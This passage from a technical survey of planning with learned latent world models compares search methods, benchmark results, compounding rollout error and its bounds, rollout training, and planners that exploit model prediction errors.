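Model predictive control (MPC) starts each new search from a real observation, which removes the error accumulated in the previous rollout. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by running DINO-WM with and without replanning. They also included gradient descent, a different search method, in the comparison.

| Search method | PointMaze | Push-T | Wall |
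|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, whole plan executed | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Gradient descent, whole plan executed | 0.22 | 0.28 | not reported |
| CEM with replanning | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Replanning raised success by 18 percentage points on PointMaze and 22 on Wall. The four-point gain on Push-T amounts to two trials out of 50, so it could be chance. Some of the improvement may come from having another attempt after a bad plan rather than from more accurate predictions.

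Planning this way is slow because every replanning step repeats the search. Zhou and colleagues report that one CEM search with DINO-WM takes 53 seconds, using 100 samples in each of ten rounds. This is still more practical than searching in a physics simulator, which takes about three seconds to advance a soft-object scene by one step, but it is far too slow for a robot that has to react to a moving object.

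Planners differ in how much of each plan they execute before replanning. In Metaworld, Terver and colleagues executed three of each plan's six predictor steps (15 environment steps) before replanning. V-JEPA 2-AC replans after every action.

### Gradient descent on the actions

CEM treats the predictor as a black box. But the predictor is a neural network, so a planner can also calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost. Gradient descent uses this information to adjust the actions directly:

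aₜ ← aₜ − η ∂C/∂aₜ

Here η is the step size. In the two-move example, the cost is (a₀ + a₁ − 3)². If the initial plan is (0, 0), the derivative of the cost with respect to each move is −6 there. One update with η = 0.25 gives the plan (1.5, 1.5), which reaches the target exactly.

That works because every small step towards 3 lowers the cost. In the Wall task this is often untrue. Suppose the agent stands on the left of the wall, the goal is directly opposite on the right, and the door is at the top. The best plan near the starting guess presses the agent against the wall. Any small change towards the door leaves the agent further from the goal at the end of the plan, which raises the cost, so gradient descent stays at this plan, called a local minimum. The cost only falls again if the whole plan changes at once, so that the agent goes up, through the door and back down. CEM compares complete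 plans, so it can escape if just one of its samples passes through the door.

Terver and colleagues saw gradient descent fail in this way on Wall, and CEM sometimes failed there too. In another failure, an agent that started near the edge of the image moved to the edge and stayed there. No wall causes this, which suggests that distances between features can themselves create traps.

Long plans are also difficult for gradient planners, because finding the effect of the first action requires multiplying together the derivatives of all the later predictions, and the product can become extremely large or small. Maes and colleagues mention unstable updates over long horizons as a main limitation of these planners.

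### Four optimisers on the same models

Terver and colleagues compared CEM with gradient descent, Adam and NeverGrad. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number in the plan. NeverGrad is a library of optimisers that do not need gradients, and its automatic selection always chose a close relative of CEM that explores for longer before settling on a plan. The table gives their results for DINO-WM with squared differences as the cost. The figures are success rates in per cent, except those for DROID, which are action scores.

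| Task | CEM | NeverGrad | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 81.6 | 54.2 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Wall | 64.1 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Push-T | 66.0 | 47.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Metaworld Reach | 44.8 | 28.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Metaworld Reach-Wall | 35.1 | 27.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Robocasa Reach | 19.1 | 25.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Robocasa Place | 21.7 | 27.1 | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| DROID | 39.4 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

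The gradient methods fail almost completely on Wall and do badly on PointMaze and Push-T, as expected for tasks that need detours. In Push-T, for example, the pusher may have to go around the block before pushing it in the right direction. On the two Metaworld tasks, the gradient methods beat CEM by about 15 to 17 points, which Terver and colleagues attribute to a smooth cost and goals that the arm can approach directly.

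That advantage depends on the model. With the improved model that Terver and colleagues propose, CEM reached 58.2% on Metaworld Reach and Adam 55.3%, a difference well within the noise. The agent can also replan on Metaworld, which gives it a chance to leave a poor local minimum, whereas on Wall, PointMaze and Push-T it had to execute its first plan in full. The contrast between the tasks may therefore overstate the effect of the cost function's shape.

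Terver and colleagues also say that gradient methods do reasonably well on Robocasa. Their results with DINO-WM support this for Place but not for Reach, and with their improved model Adam scored only 10.5% on Place and 0% on Reach. The zeros on DROID make performance look worse than it was, because the score is zero whenever the average action error exceeds 0.1.

NeverGrad needs no tuning, whereas CEM was tuned with a grid search. Terver and colleagues recommend NeverGrad as a practical choice for new robot data because it performs about as well as CEM on such data. The two do perform similarly on Robocasa, but on DROID the improved model scored 48.2 with CEM and 39.9 with NeverGrad, a difference several times larger than the reported variation. CEM remains the safer default when there is time to tune it.

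### Gradient planners that also optimise the states

The poor results of plain gradient descent come partly from how it sets up the problem. Only the actions can vary, and every later state follows from them through a long chain of predictions. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) introduces GRASP (Gradient RelAxed Stochastic Planner), which breaks the chain by treating the intermediate states as unknowns too. Control engineers call this approach collocation. In its simplest form, the planner fixes s₀ to the current latent state and sₕ to the goal, and then looks for states and actions that minimise

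Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − P(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

Each term measures how far one step of the plan departs from what the model predicts. In the two-move example, the planner could guess that the point will be at 1 after the first move. The first action then only has to move the point from 0 to 1, and the second from 1 to 3. The computer can evaluate both steps in parallel because neither depends on the other's result.

During the search, the states need not form a possible sequence. An agent might "jump" through a wall between two states, which adds a high penalty for that step. This freedom makes it easier to move from a bad plan to a good one, but the final plan is only usable if its penalties are close to zero.

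GRASP also adds random noise to the states so that the search can leave local minima. It avoids using gradients with respect to the predictor's state input, which are very sensitive in models with high-dimensional visual features. If it used them, the optimiser could alter the features in ways that no real scene would produce, a problem related to that of plans that exploit the model's errors.

In the paper's long-horizon experiments, GRASP had a higher success rate than both CEM and plain gradient descent and found its plans faster. So the failures on Wall and Push-T show that gradients work badly when the planner adjusts only the actions and the task requires a detour, not that they work badly in general. Maes and colleagues include GRASP in their *stable-worldmodel* software, which makes it easier to test on other models.

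### DINO-WM against other world models

Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with IRIS, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on all six of their tasks. They trained every model on the same recordings and used MPC to plan with each one.

| Task | DINO-WM | IRIS | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wall | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reacher | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
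| Push-T | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Rope (lower is better) | 0.41 | 1.11 | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| Granular (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 1.21 |

DINO-WM leads clearly on Reacher, Push-T and Rope. On Granular its lead over IRIS is smaller, and with only ten trials it is uncertain.

The comparison removed the rewards that the other three models were designed to use. This matters most for TD-MPC2, which relies on rewards to learn which image features to keep. Its scores of zero are therefore almost no evidence of how well it performs in normal use. To check whether a faulty implementation caused its 12% on Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained it in the usual way on tasks from its original paper. They suspect that its planner chooses actions outside the training data, for which its predictions are wrong.

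The comparison therefore does not show that DINO-WM would beat DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2 on a task with a well-defined reward.

### Why DINO-WM has several scores on Push-T

In their main results, three studies give DINO-WM success rates of 90%, 66% and 92% on Push-T. The researchers tested it in different ways.

| Study | Success | Start and goal | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 90% | Random start, goal feasible within 25 steps | Yes |
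| Terver and colleagues | 66% | From a held-out recording, 30 steps apart | No |
| Maes and colleagues | 92% | From a single recording, a fixed number of steps apart | Yes |

Replanning is the most visible difference, but it can explain only a small part of the gap. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, DINO-WM still reached 86% when it executed the whole plan without taking a new observation, 20 points above the 66% reported by Terver and colleagues.

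The choice of goals probably explains some of the remaining difference. Terver and colleagues set each goal at the state the recording reached after 30 steps, the length of one full plan, so the agent had no steps to spare. Zhou and colleagues used 25 steps as an upper limit. Terver and colleagues also averaged results over several late stages of training and three training runs, which gives a more reliable and often lower figure than testing a single trained model. Their CEM kept ten elites, while the original kept 30. No experiment has tested these possible causes separately.

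The choice of goals may also explain why DINO-WM scored 20% on unmodified Push-T in the robustness tests by Maes and colleagues. Their software offers recorded and random goals, and they describe random goals as the natural choice for robustness tests. If they used random goals there, many would have been much further away or harder to reach than in the test that gave 92%.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

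Simulated tasks do not show whether this kind of planning works with a real arm, real friction and an ordinary camera. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. They used the same weights in both and collected no new data there. The model received images from one uncalibrated, low-resolution camera, which the team placed by hand after trying several positions.

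The simplest task was to move the gripper to the place shown in a goal picture. In the three examples that Assran and colleagues plotted, the gripper moved closer to the goal with every action and ended within four centimetres of it. The harder tasks were grasping an object, moving while holding one, and picking an object up and placing it elsewhere. Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, with different object positions and starting poses.

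Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, which they had trained further on all of DROID to imitate the recorded actions. Octo had already been trained on more than a million robot trajectories, while V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on about 23,000. In the second laboratory they also tested Cosmos, the video generator, with the same CEM planner. All figures are percentages of successful trials.

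| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 | not tested | 60 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 | not tested | 70 |
| Pick and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick and place a box | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

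Each entry in the first two columns is based on 20 trials, so the differences on the cup tasks and on picking and placing a box are too large to be due to chance. The five-point difference on moving a box is equivalent to the result of one trial. Octo dates from 2024, so the results do not show how V-JEPA 2-AC compares with stronger policies, such as the π series from the company Physical Intelligence.

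V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in only 25% of the trials that involved grasping the box but in 65% of the longer pick-and-place trials with the box, which is odd because those also require a grasp. Assran and colleagues do not explain the difference. The tasks may have differed in their starting positions or in how helpful the goal images were, so the rates are better for comparing models on one task than for ranking the tasks by difficulty.

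For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues gave the model a picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, in addition to the final goal. The planner worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four, switching automatically. A person had therefore already divided the task into stages, which hierarchical planners are meant to do without human help.

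In the comparison with Cosmos, the planning horizon was a single step, so V-JEPA 2-AC only had to predict the result of one action before observing the scene again. The comparison is strong evidence that the model can guide a robot through a series of short moves in an unfamiliar room. It hardly tests long rollouts, because the model never had to make predictions from its own earlier predictions.

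Short horizons also keep search time manageable. A pick-and-place attempt takes 18 planning steps. Planning all of them takes just under five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC, at 16 seconds per action, but would take 72 minutes with Cosmos, at four minutes per action. Assran and colleagues suggest reducing planning time further by using a policy to supply the starting plan, as Chahe and Zhou later did for navigation, or by using gradients.

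A plot of V-JEPA 2-AC's planning cost for single movements formed a fairly smooth bowl, which gave some reason to expect gradient planners to work. But Terver and colleagues' retrained V-JEPA 2-AC scored zero on the DROID recordings with gradient planners, compared with 42.9 with CEM. The plot varied one movement in two directions, while the DROID test required three successive actions and included contact with objects. A cost that is smooth for a single free movement can still have many local minima over a whole plan.

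## Why prediction errors grow over a rollout, and how training can slow the growth

When the planning horizon is one step, as in the comparison of V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, the predictor always starts from a real image. In a longer plan, it must make every prediction after the first from its own output, which teacher forcing does not train it to do.

### A bound on the accumulated error

Terver and colleagues bound the accumulated error using two quantities. The one-step error δ is the largest distance between the predicted and true next latent states when the predictor is given true latent states as input. The Lipschitz constant Λ is the largest factor by which the predictor can multiply the distance between two input states under the same action. If Λ is 1.2, two latent states 0.1 apart lead to predictions at most 0.12 apart under the same action.

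Write eₖ for the distance between the predicted and the true latent state after k predictions. A rollout starts from a real image, so e₀ = 0. After that, the difference between prediction and truth splits into two parts:

ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁ = [P(ẑₖ, aₖ) − P(zₖ, aₖ)] + [P(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁]

The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the predictor, so its length is at most Λeₖ. The second is the new error that the predictor would make even from a true input, which is at most δ. The triangle inequality states that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

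eₖ₊₁ ≤ Λeₖ + δ

Starting from zero, this gives e₁ ≤ δ, then e₂ ≤ δ(1 + Λ), then e₃ ≤ δ(1 + Λ + Λ²), and so on. Adding up the series for a horizon of H predictions gives

error(H) ≤ δ(Λᴴ − 1)/(Λ − 1)

or simply Hδ when Λ is exactly 1. The table works this out for δ = 0.01.

| Λ | Bound after 5 steps | Bound after 25 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.074 | 4.7 | Grows exponentially |
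| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Grows by 0.01 per step |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.050 | Levels off at δ/(1 − Λ) = 0.05 |

All three predictors are equally accurate over one step. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses the same argument to explain that one-step training controls planning only indirectly, because it lowers δ but does not limit Λ. The idea is older than these models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this form to Kavosh Asadi and colleagues in 2018.

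A tighter bound would require further assumptions, because a very simple predictor reaches this one. Terver and colleagues give an example in which the true state stays at 0 and the predictor is P(z) = Λz + δ. Because the true state is 0, each prediction equals its error. The error is δ after one step and Λδ + δ after two, and it equals the bound at every step.

Most real predictors take several past states as input, and each may contain an error. Terver and colleagues give each input its own constant, and the bound levels off only if these constants add up to less than one. With 0.7 for the latest state and 0.5 for the one before, the bound eventually grows by about 14% per step. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) instead treats the whole stack of recent states as one large state, and notes that the constant must then cover the complete update of the stack. This constant can never fall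 below one, because the update copies the newest state, including any error, unchanged into the history.

### Measured error curves

A worst-case bound can be far larger than the error that actually occurs. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM on Push-T and found that one step magnified a small change in the latest latent state by up to about 2.46 times. Λ must be at least that large, so the bound allows an error of about 45 million times δ after 20 steps. The error they measured grew by a factor of 12.8 over 20 steps.

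The gap arises because a predictor stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the direction it stretches most can change from one step to the next. Across all 20 steps together, the strongest magnification was about 21.5, far below 2.46 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 66 million. Terver and colleagues also prove that the error must grow exponentially under certain conditions, one of which is that the predictor stretches every direction at every step. LeWM's slow error growth suggests that it doesn't meet this condition.

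The best error curve for frozen features comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*. They ran DINO-WM on 1,008 held-out stretches of Push-T recordings, gave it the recorded actions and compared its predictions with the true DINOv2 patch features. The mean squared error was 0.099 at five predictor steps, 0.154 at ten, 0.220 at 15 and 0.284 at 20, so every five further steps added about 0.06. Squared error grows linearly like this if each step adds an error in an unrelated direction and the predictor magnifies earlier errors only slightly. The distance between predicted and true features, the square root of these figures, grew only 1.7-fold between steps 5 and 20, whereas the bound for Λ = 1 grows fourfold.

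DINO-WM's error on Push-T therefore grows without diverging, at least over 100 environment steps. But the test used actions like those in the training data, and a planner may choose different ones. The squared error is also an average over 196 patches, most of which show background, so a small average can hide a large error in the few patches that show the block.

### Fewer predictions for the same stretch of time

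Frameskip reduces the number of times an error can pass through the predictor. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a plan covering 25 environment steps needs five predictions because the frameskip is five. With δ = 0.01 and Λ = 1.2, going from 25 predictions to five would lower the bound from 4.7 to 0.074.

That comparison overstates the benefit of frameskip, because a predictor that jumps five steps at once has a harder task and its own values of δ and Λ. If it were only as accurate as five small predictions in a row, its error per jump would be 0.074, its Lipschitz constant would be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the bound after five jumps would again be 4.7. Frameskip helps only if predicting the jump directly is more accurate than chaining small steps. This is plausible, since training compares the end of the jump with a real frame and the jump involves no intermediate predictions.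 Larger jumps also have drawbacks, which matter more for planners that work on several timescales.

### Training on the model's own predictions

A more direct remedy is to let the predictor practise on its own output. A multistep rollout loss runs the predictor several times in a row during training and compares the result with the true latent state at that time. For two steps, the extra term is

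L₂ = ‖P(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − zₜ₊₂‖², where ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ)

Terver and colleagues add this to the ordinary teacher-forcing loss L₁, so a model trained with K steps minimises L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K.

Training changes each weight according to its effect on the loss. In L₂ the weights act twice, first in producing ẑₜ₊₁ and then in using it. Full backpropagation traces both effects, while truncated backpropagation treats ẑₜ₊₁ as fixed data and traces only the second. Terver and colleagues got higher success rates and shorter training with the truncated version. Truncation also stops training from adjusting the first prediction to make it a convenient input to the second, so the predictor has to learn to produce the right next state from a slightly wrong current one.

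The predictor can correct an error in its input only if the input shows some sign of being wrong, such as features that no real image would produce. If the first prediction instead describes an ordinary scene with the cup a centimetre too far left, the sensible next prediction keeps that error. An earlier real frame in the input might reveal the mistake. This may be why, in experiments by Terver and colleagues, a variant that used only predictions as input in later passes did worse than variants that mixed true and predicted states, as happens in planning.

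Training a model on its own predictions can make it less accurate on true inputs, because a network with limited capacity has to fit both. In terms of the bound, Terver and colleagues expect more rollout steps to raise δ and lower Λ. The best number of steps depends on the environment. In simulation, planning success rose when training went from one rollout step to two, then fell with more steps. On the DROID robot recordings, six steps worked best, which was the most they tried. They suggest that δ matters more in simulation because the physics is clean, while robustness helps more with noisy real recordings.

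This explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured the two quantities in these models. The six-step models also needed a longer history window of up to seven frames and trained with half the usual batch size. Longer histories hurt performance in simulation and helped on DROID up to five frames, so part of the contrast may come from the window. This problem doesn't affect the fall in performance from two steps to three in simulation.

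The best number of rollout steps for training also did not match the planning horizon in either setting. Two-step rollouts worked best in simulation, where plans covered six predictions, and six-step rollouts worked best on DROID, where plans covered three. On Push-T, adding the second step lengthened each pass through the data only from 48 to 49 minutes on 32 graphics cards, while six-step training took 64 minutes.

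Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, tested more directly whether a rollout loss reduces magnification. They trained small recurrent models and, for pairs of latent states, divided the distance between the two states after 20 predictions by their starting distance. On Moving-MNIST, which has videos of drifting handwritten digits and no actions, the rollout loss reduced the 95th percentile of this ratio from 4.96 to 1.01 and halved the prediction error at step 20. The smallest weight they gave the loss produced almost all of the gain, and increasing the weight left the error unchanged.

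The effect was weaker in models that took actions as input. On Pendulum, where the task is to swing up a rod, the ratio fell from 2.51 to 1.74. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, it stayed around 3, although the prediction error fell. A ratio of 3 over 20 steps is only about 6% per step, so neither model was close to explosive growth. Bhand and Joshi also warn that their planning results on Pendulum are evidence against the idea that a lower ratio makes plans better. Their results support the claim that rollout training can reduce magnification, but they don't establish how much this helps a planner.

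### The miscomputed loss in V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC was meant to be trained on two-step rollouts, but when Terver and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they found a mistake in the code behind its published results. In the second step, the predictor receives the true first state z₁ and its own prediction of the second state, ẑ₂, and should predict the third state. The code compared its output with the second state instead, so the predictor learned to repeat its most recent input, ẑ₂, instead of predicting the next state.

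They corrected the loss and retrained the model. The retrained version scored 42.9 on their DROID test, much higher than the published version. Yet when they turned both versions' predictions into pictures, the quality was very similar. The published model also seemed to pass a simple check in which the researchers fixed the robot's actions in advance. The gripper either closes on a cup and moves up, which should lift the cup, or opens and moves up, which should not.

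Decoded pictures are thus a weak test of a world model. A person looking at them can see when a prediction is badly wrong, but can't judge the small differences in distance between hundreds of candidate outcomes that a planner depends on. The faulty loss may also explain why V-JEPA 2-AC did well on real robots and poorly here. The robot planned with a horizon of one prediction, so it never used the second step that the loss had damaged, while the DROID test used a horizon of three.

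### Predictors that are linear in the state

Rollout training leaves the form of the predictor alone. Zhang and colleagues changed the form itself. In September 2026 they introduced SALT (State-Affine Latent Transition), which replaces LeWM's transformer with

ẑₜ₊₁ = A(aₜ)zₜ + b(aₜ)

The action selects a matrix A and a vector b. The next state is As + b, an affine function of the current state s.

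In an affine predictor, the effect of an error doesn't depend on the state. If the input is wrong by d, the output is wrong by exactly A(aₜ)d plus any new error the step adds. Suppose the latent state is a single number and there are two actions, one with A = 1.2 and one with A = 0.5. An error of 0.01 that passes through the first action and then the second becomes 0.01 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.006. In a transformer, these factors change with the state, so a rollout that has drifted may magnify errors differently from one that has not.

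SALT also trains on rollouts of five predictions. Like LeWM, it trains its encoder from scratch together with the predictor. Zhang and colleagues compared SALT and LeWM using the same planner, with goals 25 environment steps away and 150 trials per task.

| Task | LeWM (% success) | SALT (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 90.7 | 98.0 |
| Reacher | 85.3 | 90.7 |
| Push-T | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| OGBench Cube | 67.3 | 94.0 |
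| Average | 82.7 | 92.7 |

SALT was better on average even though its one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as LeWM's. On Push-T, its rollout error was higher than LeWM's for the first four steps and lower afterwards. Over 20 steps, SALT's error grew 6.3-fold and LeWM's grew 12.8-fold. As the bound implies, a predictor with a larger δ can still end up closer to the truth if it magnifies errors less.

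The planning results fit that explanation less well. Success on Push-T rose by less than one point, even though the slower error growth is well documented there. Success on Cube rose by almost 27 points, but the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon, so something other than the size of the error must explain most of that gain. Zhang and colleagues found that it came mainly from fewer trials in which the model predicted a good outcome for a plan that then failed when the robot carried it out. Such failures fell from 23.3% of trials to 2.0%. Cube scores should also be compared with the 42% success rate of random actions.

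The effect of rollout training depended on the predictor. With one-step training, SALT averaged 84.4%, barely above LeWM's 82.7%. Rollout training raised SALT to 92.7% but lowered LeWM to 77.8%. LeWM's drop agrees with Terver and colleagues' finding that long training rollouts hurt performance in simulation. The procedure may also have contributed, because only the first of the five predictions in Zhang and colleagues' rollouts starts from a true state, whereas Terver and colleagues keep the full teacher-forcing loss alongside the rollout loss. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so differences of a few points could also be due to chance variation in training.

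SALT's predictor has 0.7 million parameters, compared with 11.6 million for LeWM's, and planning takes about a third as long as with LeWM. Long plans are still unreliable, though. When the agent had to carry out 100 environment steps before looking again, with goals 100 steps away, SALT succeeded in 20% of Push-T trials and LeWM in 16%.

It is unknown whether the idea would work with frozen encoders. SALT's encoder can adapt until the motion in its features is close to affine, but a frozen DINOv2 can't adapt in this way. The matrices would also be much larger. SALT's latent state has 192 numbers, so each of its matrices has about 37,000 entries. DINO-WM's state has 75,264 numbers, so a full matrix would have about 5.7 billion entries, and a version for patch features would need a much sparser structure.

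### Predicting all future steps at once

Another way to stop errors from re-entering the predictor is to avoid feeding its predictions back into it. A rollout of any length is a function of the starting state and the actions, so a network can learn that function directly. PPWM (Parallel Predictive World Models), introduced by Feng and colleagues in October 2026, does this by predicting ten latent states in one pass.

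The network receives the recent states and one slot for each future step. The slot for step k contains a summary of the actions up to that step. The slots exchange information under a causal mask, as frames do in DINO-WM. The network then turns the slots into latent states, none of which becomes an input for another. Within the ten steps, an error in one output therefore cannot affect the next output, although errors inside the network can still spread from slot to slot. Beyond ten steps, the model has to start a second pass from its own predictions, so errors in those outputs can affect later ones.

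Parallel prediction is the only one of these changes to the predictor that researchers have tested on frozen DINOv2 features. Feng and colleagues converted DINO-WM to parallel prediction and repeated the Push-T measurement. The squared error fell by 19% at five steps, from 0.099 to 0.080, and by 36% at 20 steps, from 0.284 to 0.181. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, because the parallel version started from DINO-WM's published weights, which had been trained on one-step targets, and then trained further on ten-step targets. A DINO-WM trained with a rollout loss would have been a stricter comparison. They did not test planning with either version.

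Feng and colleagues tested planning with LeWM by keeping its encoder fixed, replacing the predictor, and having the agent carry out plans of 50 environment steps without new observations. The table shows the mean squared error over the first 15 predictions and the share of trials that ended at the goal. Both models used the same planning cost.

| Task | Error, LeWM | Error, parallel | Success, LeWM (%) | Success, parallel (%) |
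|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench Cube | 0.046 | 0.027 | 28.7 | 32.3 |
| Push-T | 0.185 | 0.095 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| TwoRoom | 0.271 | 0.116 | 49.7 | 54.3 |
| Reacher | 0.027 | 0.001 | 64.3 | 96.7 |

Prediction error fell on every task. On Reacher it fell by a factor of about 24, and the success rate also rose sharply. On Push-T the error halved, but the success rate hardly changed. Each success rate comes from 300 trials, too few to be sure of differences of two to five points. More accurate rollouts evidently help when prediction error limits the planner, but something else seems to limit it on Push-T.

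Removing the feedback isn't enough on its own. Fast-LeWM, an earlier model, also predicts several steps at once but doesn't exchange information between the future slots. It had lower error than LeWM on three of the tasks but much higher error on Reacher. Feng and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Anne Somalwar and colleagues, in which direct multistep prediction helps when the model cannot represent the true dynamics or see the whole state. When it can do both, learning one step at a time may need less data.

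The speed gain is more certain than the gain in success. A plan of ten predictions took 0.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.24 seconds for LeWM, because the computer no longer has to finish one step before starting the next.

### Limiting how much the predictor can magnify

Spectral normalisation could limit how much the model magnifies errors. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Terver and colleagues suggest that this could bring Λ down to about 1 and make errors grow linearly rather than exponentially, but they leave the experiment to future work.

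Normalising the layers would probably not be enough to strictly limit how much a transformer magnifies errors, because each block also adds its layers' output to its input. If that output can change by as much as the input does, the sum can change by twice as much, and six such blocks could magnify a difference up to 64 times. The limit would have to cover these additions as well.

The available experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit from such a limit. SALT includes one on the part of its matrix that all actions share. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the strongest magnification grew 4.42-fold over 20 steps instead of 4.28-fold, compared with 8.74-fold for LeWM. SALT's slower growth therefore comes almost entirely from its affine form and training. Asadi and colleagues had earlier imposed hard limits on models of CartPole and Pendulum. Bhand and Joshi report that a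 medium limit led to the best control, so tighter limits made control worse.

Contraction causes errors when it shrinks differences that persist in reality. Suppose two situations stay a distance d apart, such as a cup on the left of a table and the same cup on the right. A predictor with Λ = 0.8 must place its two predictions within 0.8d of each other. Their errors therefore add up to at least 0.2d, so at least one prediction is wrong by 0.1d or more after a single step. With δ = 0.1d, the error bound settles at 0.1d/0.2, or half the distance between the two situations. The error stays bounded, but the bound no longer guarantees that the planner can tell left from right. A predictor should contract only differences that also disappear in the real world, such as differences in the swing of a pendulum with friction.

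*LeHami* (2026) found this kind of merging in simulated physical systems, where standard predictors pulled different long rollouts together. It proposes a predictor that preserves volume in the latent space at every step, so it cannot squeeze many different states into a small region. The predictor was more accurate than two standard designs at predicting positions at long horizons on four of five systems, though at short horizons it was not the most accurate on two of them. In planning tests on a motor-driven pendulum, LeWM reached the goal more often than this predictor. Preserving volume doesn't bound the error either, because a step can stretch the space in one direction while shrinking it in another.

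### When the future is uncertain

All these predictors give a single answer for each sequence of actions. If the same state and action can lead to different outcomes, part of the one-step error is impossible to train away. For a prediction p and a random next state z′ with mean m,

average of ‖p − z′‖² = ‖p − m‖² + variance of z′

Training can bring the first term to zero by teaching the model to predict the mean. The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so more data or a larger network can't remove it. If a pushed block slides to −1 half the time and to +1 the other half, the best prediction under squared error is 0, which is wrong by 1 every time.

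In a rollout this causes a second problem, because the predictor takes 0 as its next input. The block is never at 0, so the predictor has to continue from a state that its training data may not contain. V-JEPA 2-AC's loss uses absolute differences, which favour the median of each feature. This changes the prediction but does not solve the problem, because if one of the two outcomes has a 60% chance, the model predicts that one and leaves out the other.

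A latent state may omit something that decides the outcome, such as the friction under the block or an object hidden behind the arm, so the outcome can be uncertain given that state even if the physics is deterministic. Rollout errors can also create uncertainty, because one inaccurate predicted state may correspond to several true ones. Training on long rollouts could therefore teach a model to shift its predictions towards an average of the possible outcomes, which would also make them less sensitive to their inputs. Terver and colleagues expect rollout training to reduce magnification, but this averaging might account for part of the reduction, and measuring magnification alone would not reveal it.

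Terver and colleagues give three reasons why averaging does little damage in their tests: the tasks are deterministic, the encoder discards some unpredictable detail, and replanning corrects some of the remaining error. For tasks with uncertain outcomes, they point to LeCun's extra variable or to diffusion models that generate latent states. Either could produce −1 in one sample and +1 in another. The planner would then have to roll out each action sequence several times and score it by either its average or its worst outcome.

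## When the planner exploits the model's errors

Feng and colleagues measured how DINO-WM's error grows along a rollout by giving the model recorded actions. A planner instead chooses its own actions, and it prefers those that the model predicts will end closest to the goal. These may be plans that really lead to the goal, or plans that the model wrongly predicts will end near it. This problem is distinct from compounding error because it can occur even with a one-step horizon, where error has no time to build up.

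Split the predicted cost of a plan into the real cost, computed from the image the agent would actually reach, and the model's error:

predicted cost = real cost + error

Suppose a planner samples four plans.

| Plan | Real cost | Error | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| D | 5 | +1.5 | 6.5 |

The model's errors average zero, but the planner picks C, which has a predicted cost of 1 and a real cost of 4. A smaller search that sampled only A, B and D would have given a better outcome, because the planner would have picked A, the best plan.

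Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size for plans that are equally good in reality. If the errors are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, the best-looking of N plans looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N), which is 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. This growth is slow, but the formula assumes a fixed set of plans. CEM samples each round around the best-scoring plans from the previous one, so it can move towards regions where the model's predictions are too favourable. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that the usual planning cost does not keep the search near the recorded actions, so errors that are rare in the training data can determine the result.

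An adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial images, which are optimised to fool a classifier. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) gives the example of a mosaic of colour blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with 99% probability.

### More search, worse plans

Most benchmarks measure success after replanning, which can hide a bad plan if the agent recovers from it. Tian and colleagues instead ran a single CEM search on each problem and, after every round, executed the current plan from the starting state. They used the released versions of DINO-WM on Wall (148 problems) and LeWM on Cube and TwoRoom (200 problems each). Each search ran for 30 rounds and sampled 300 action sequences per round.

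On Wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through round 30, while the real cost rose after round 11. Success fell much less on Cube, from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom, from 80% to 77%.

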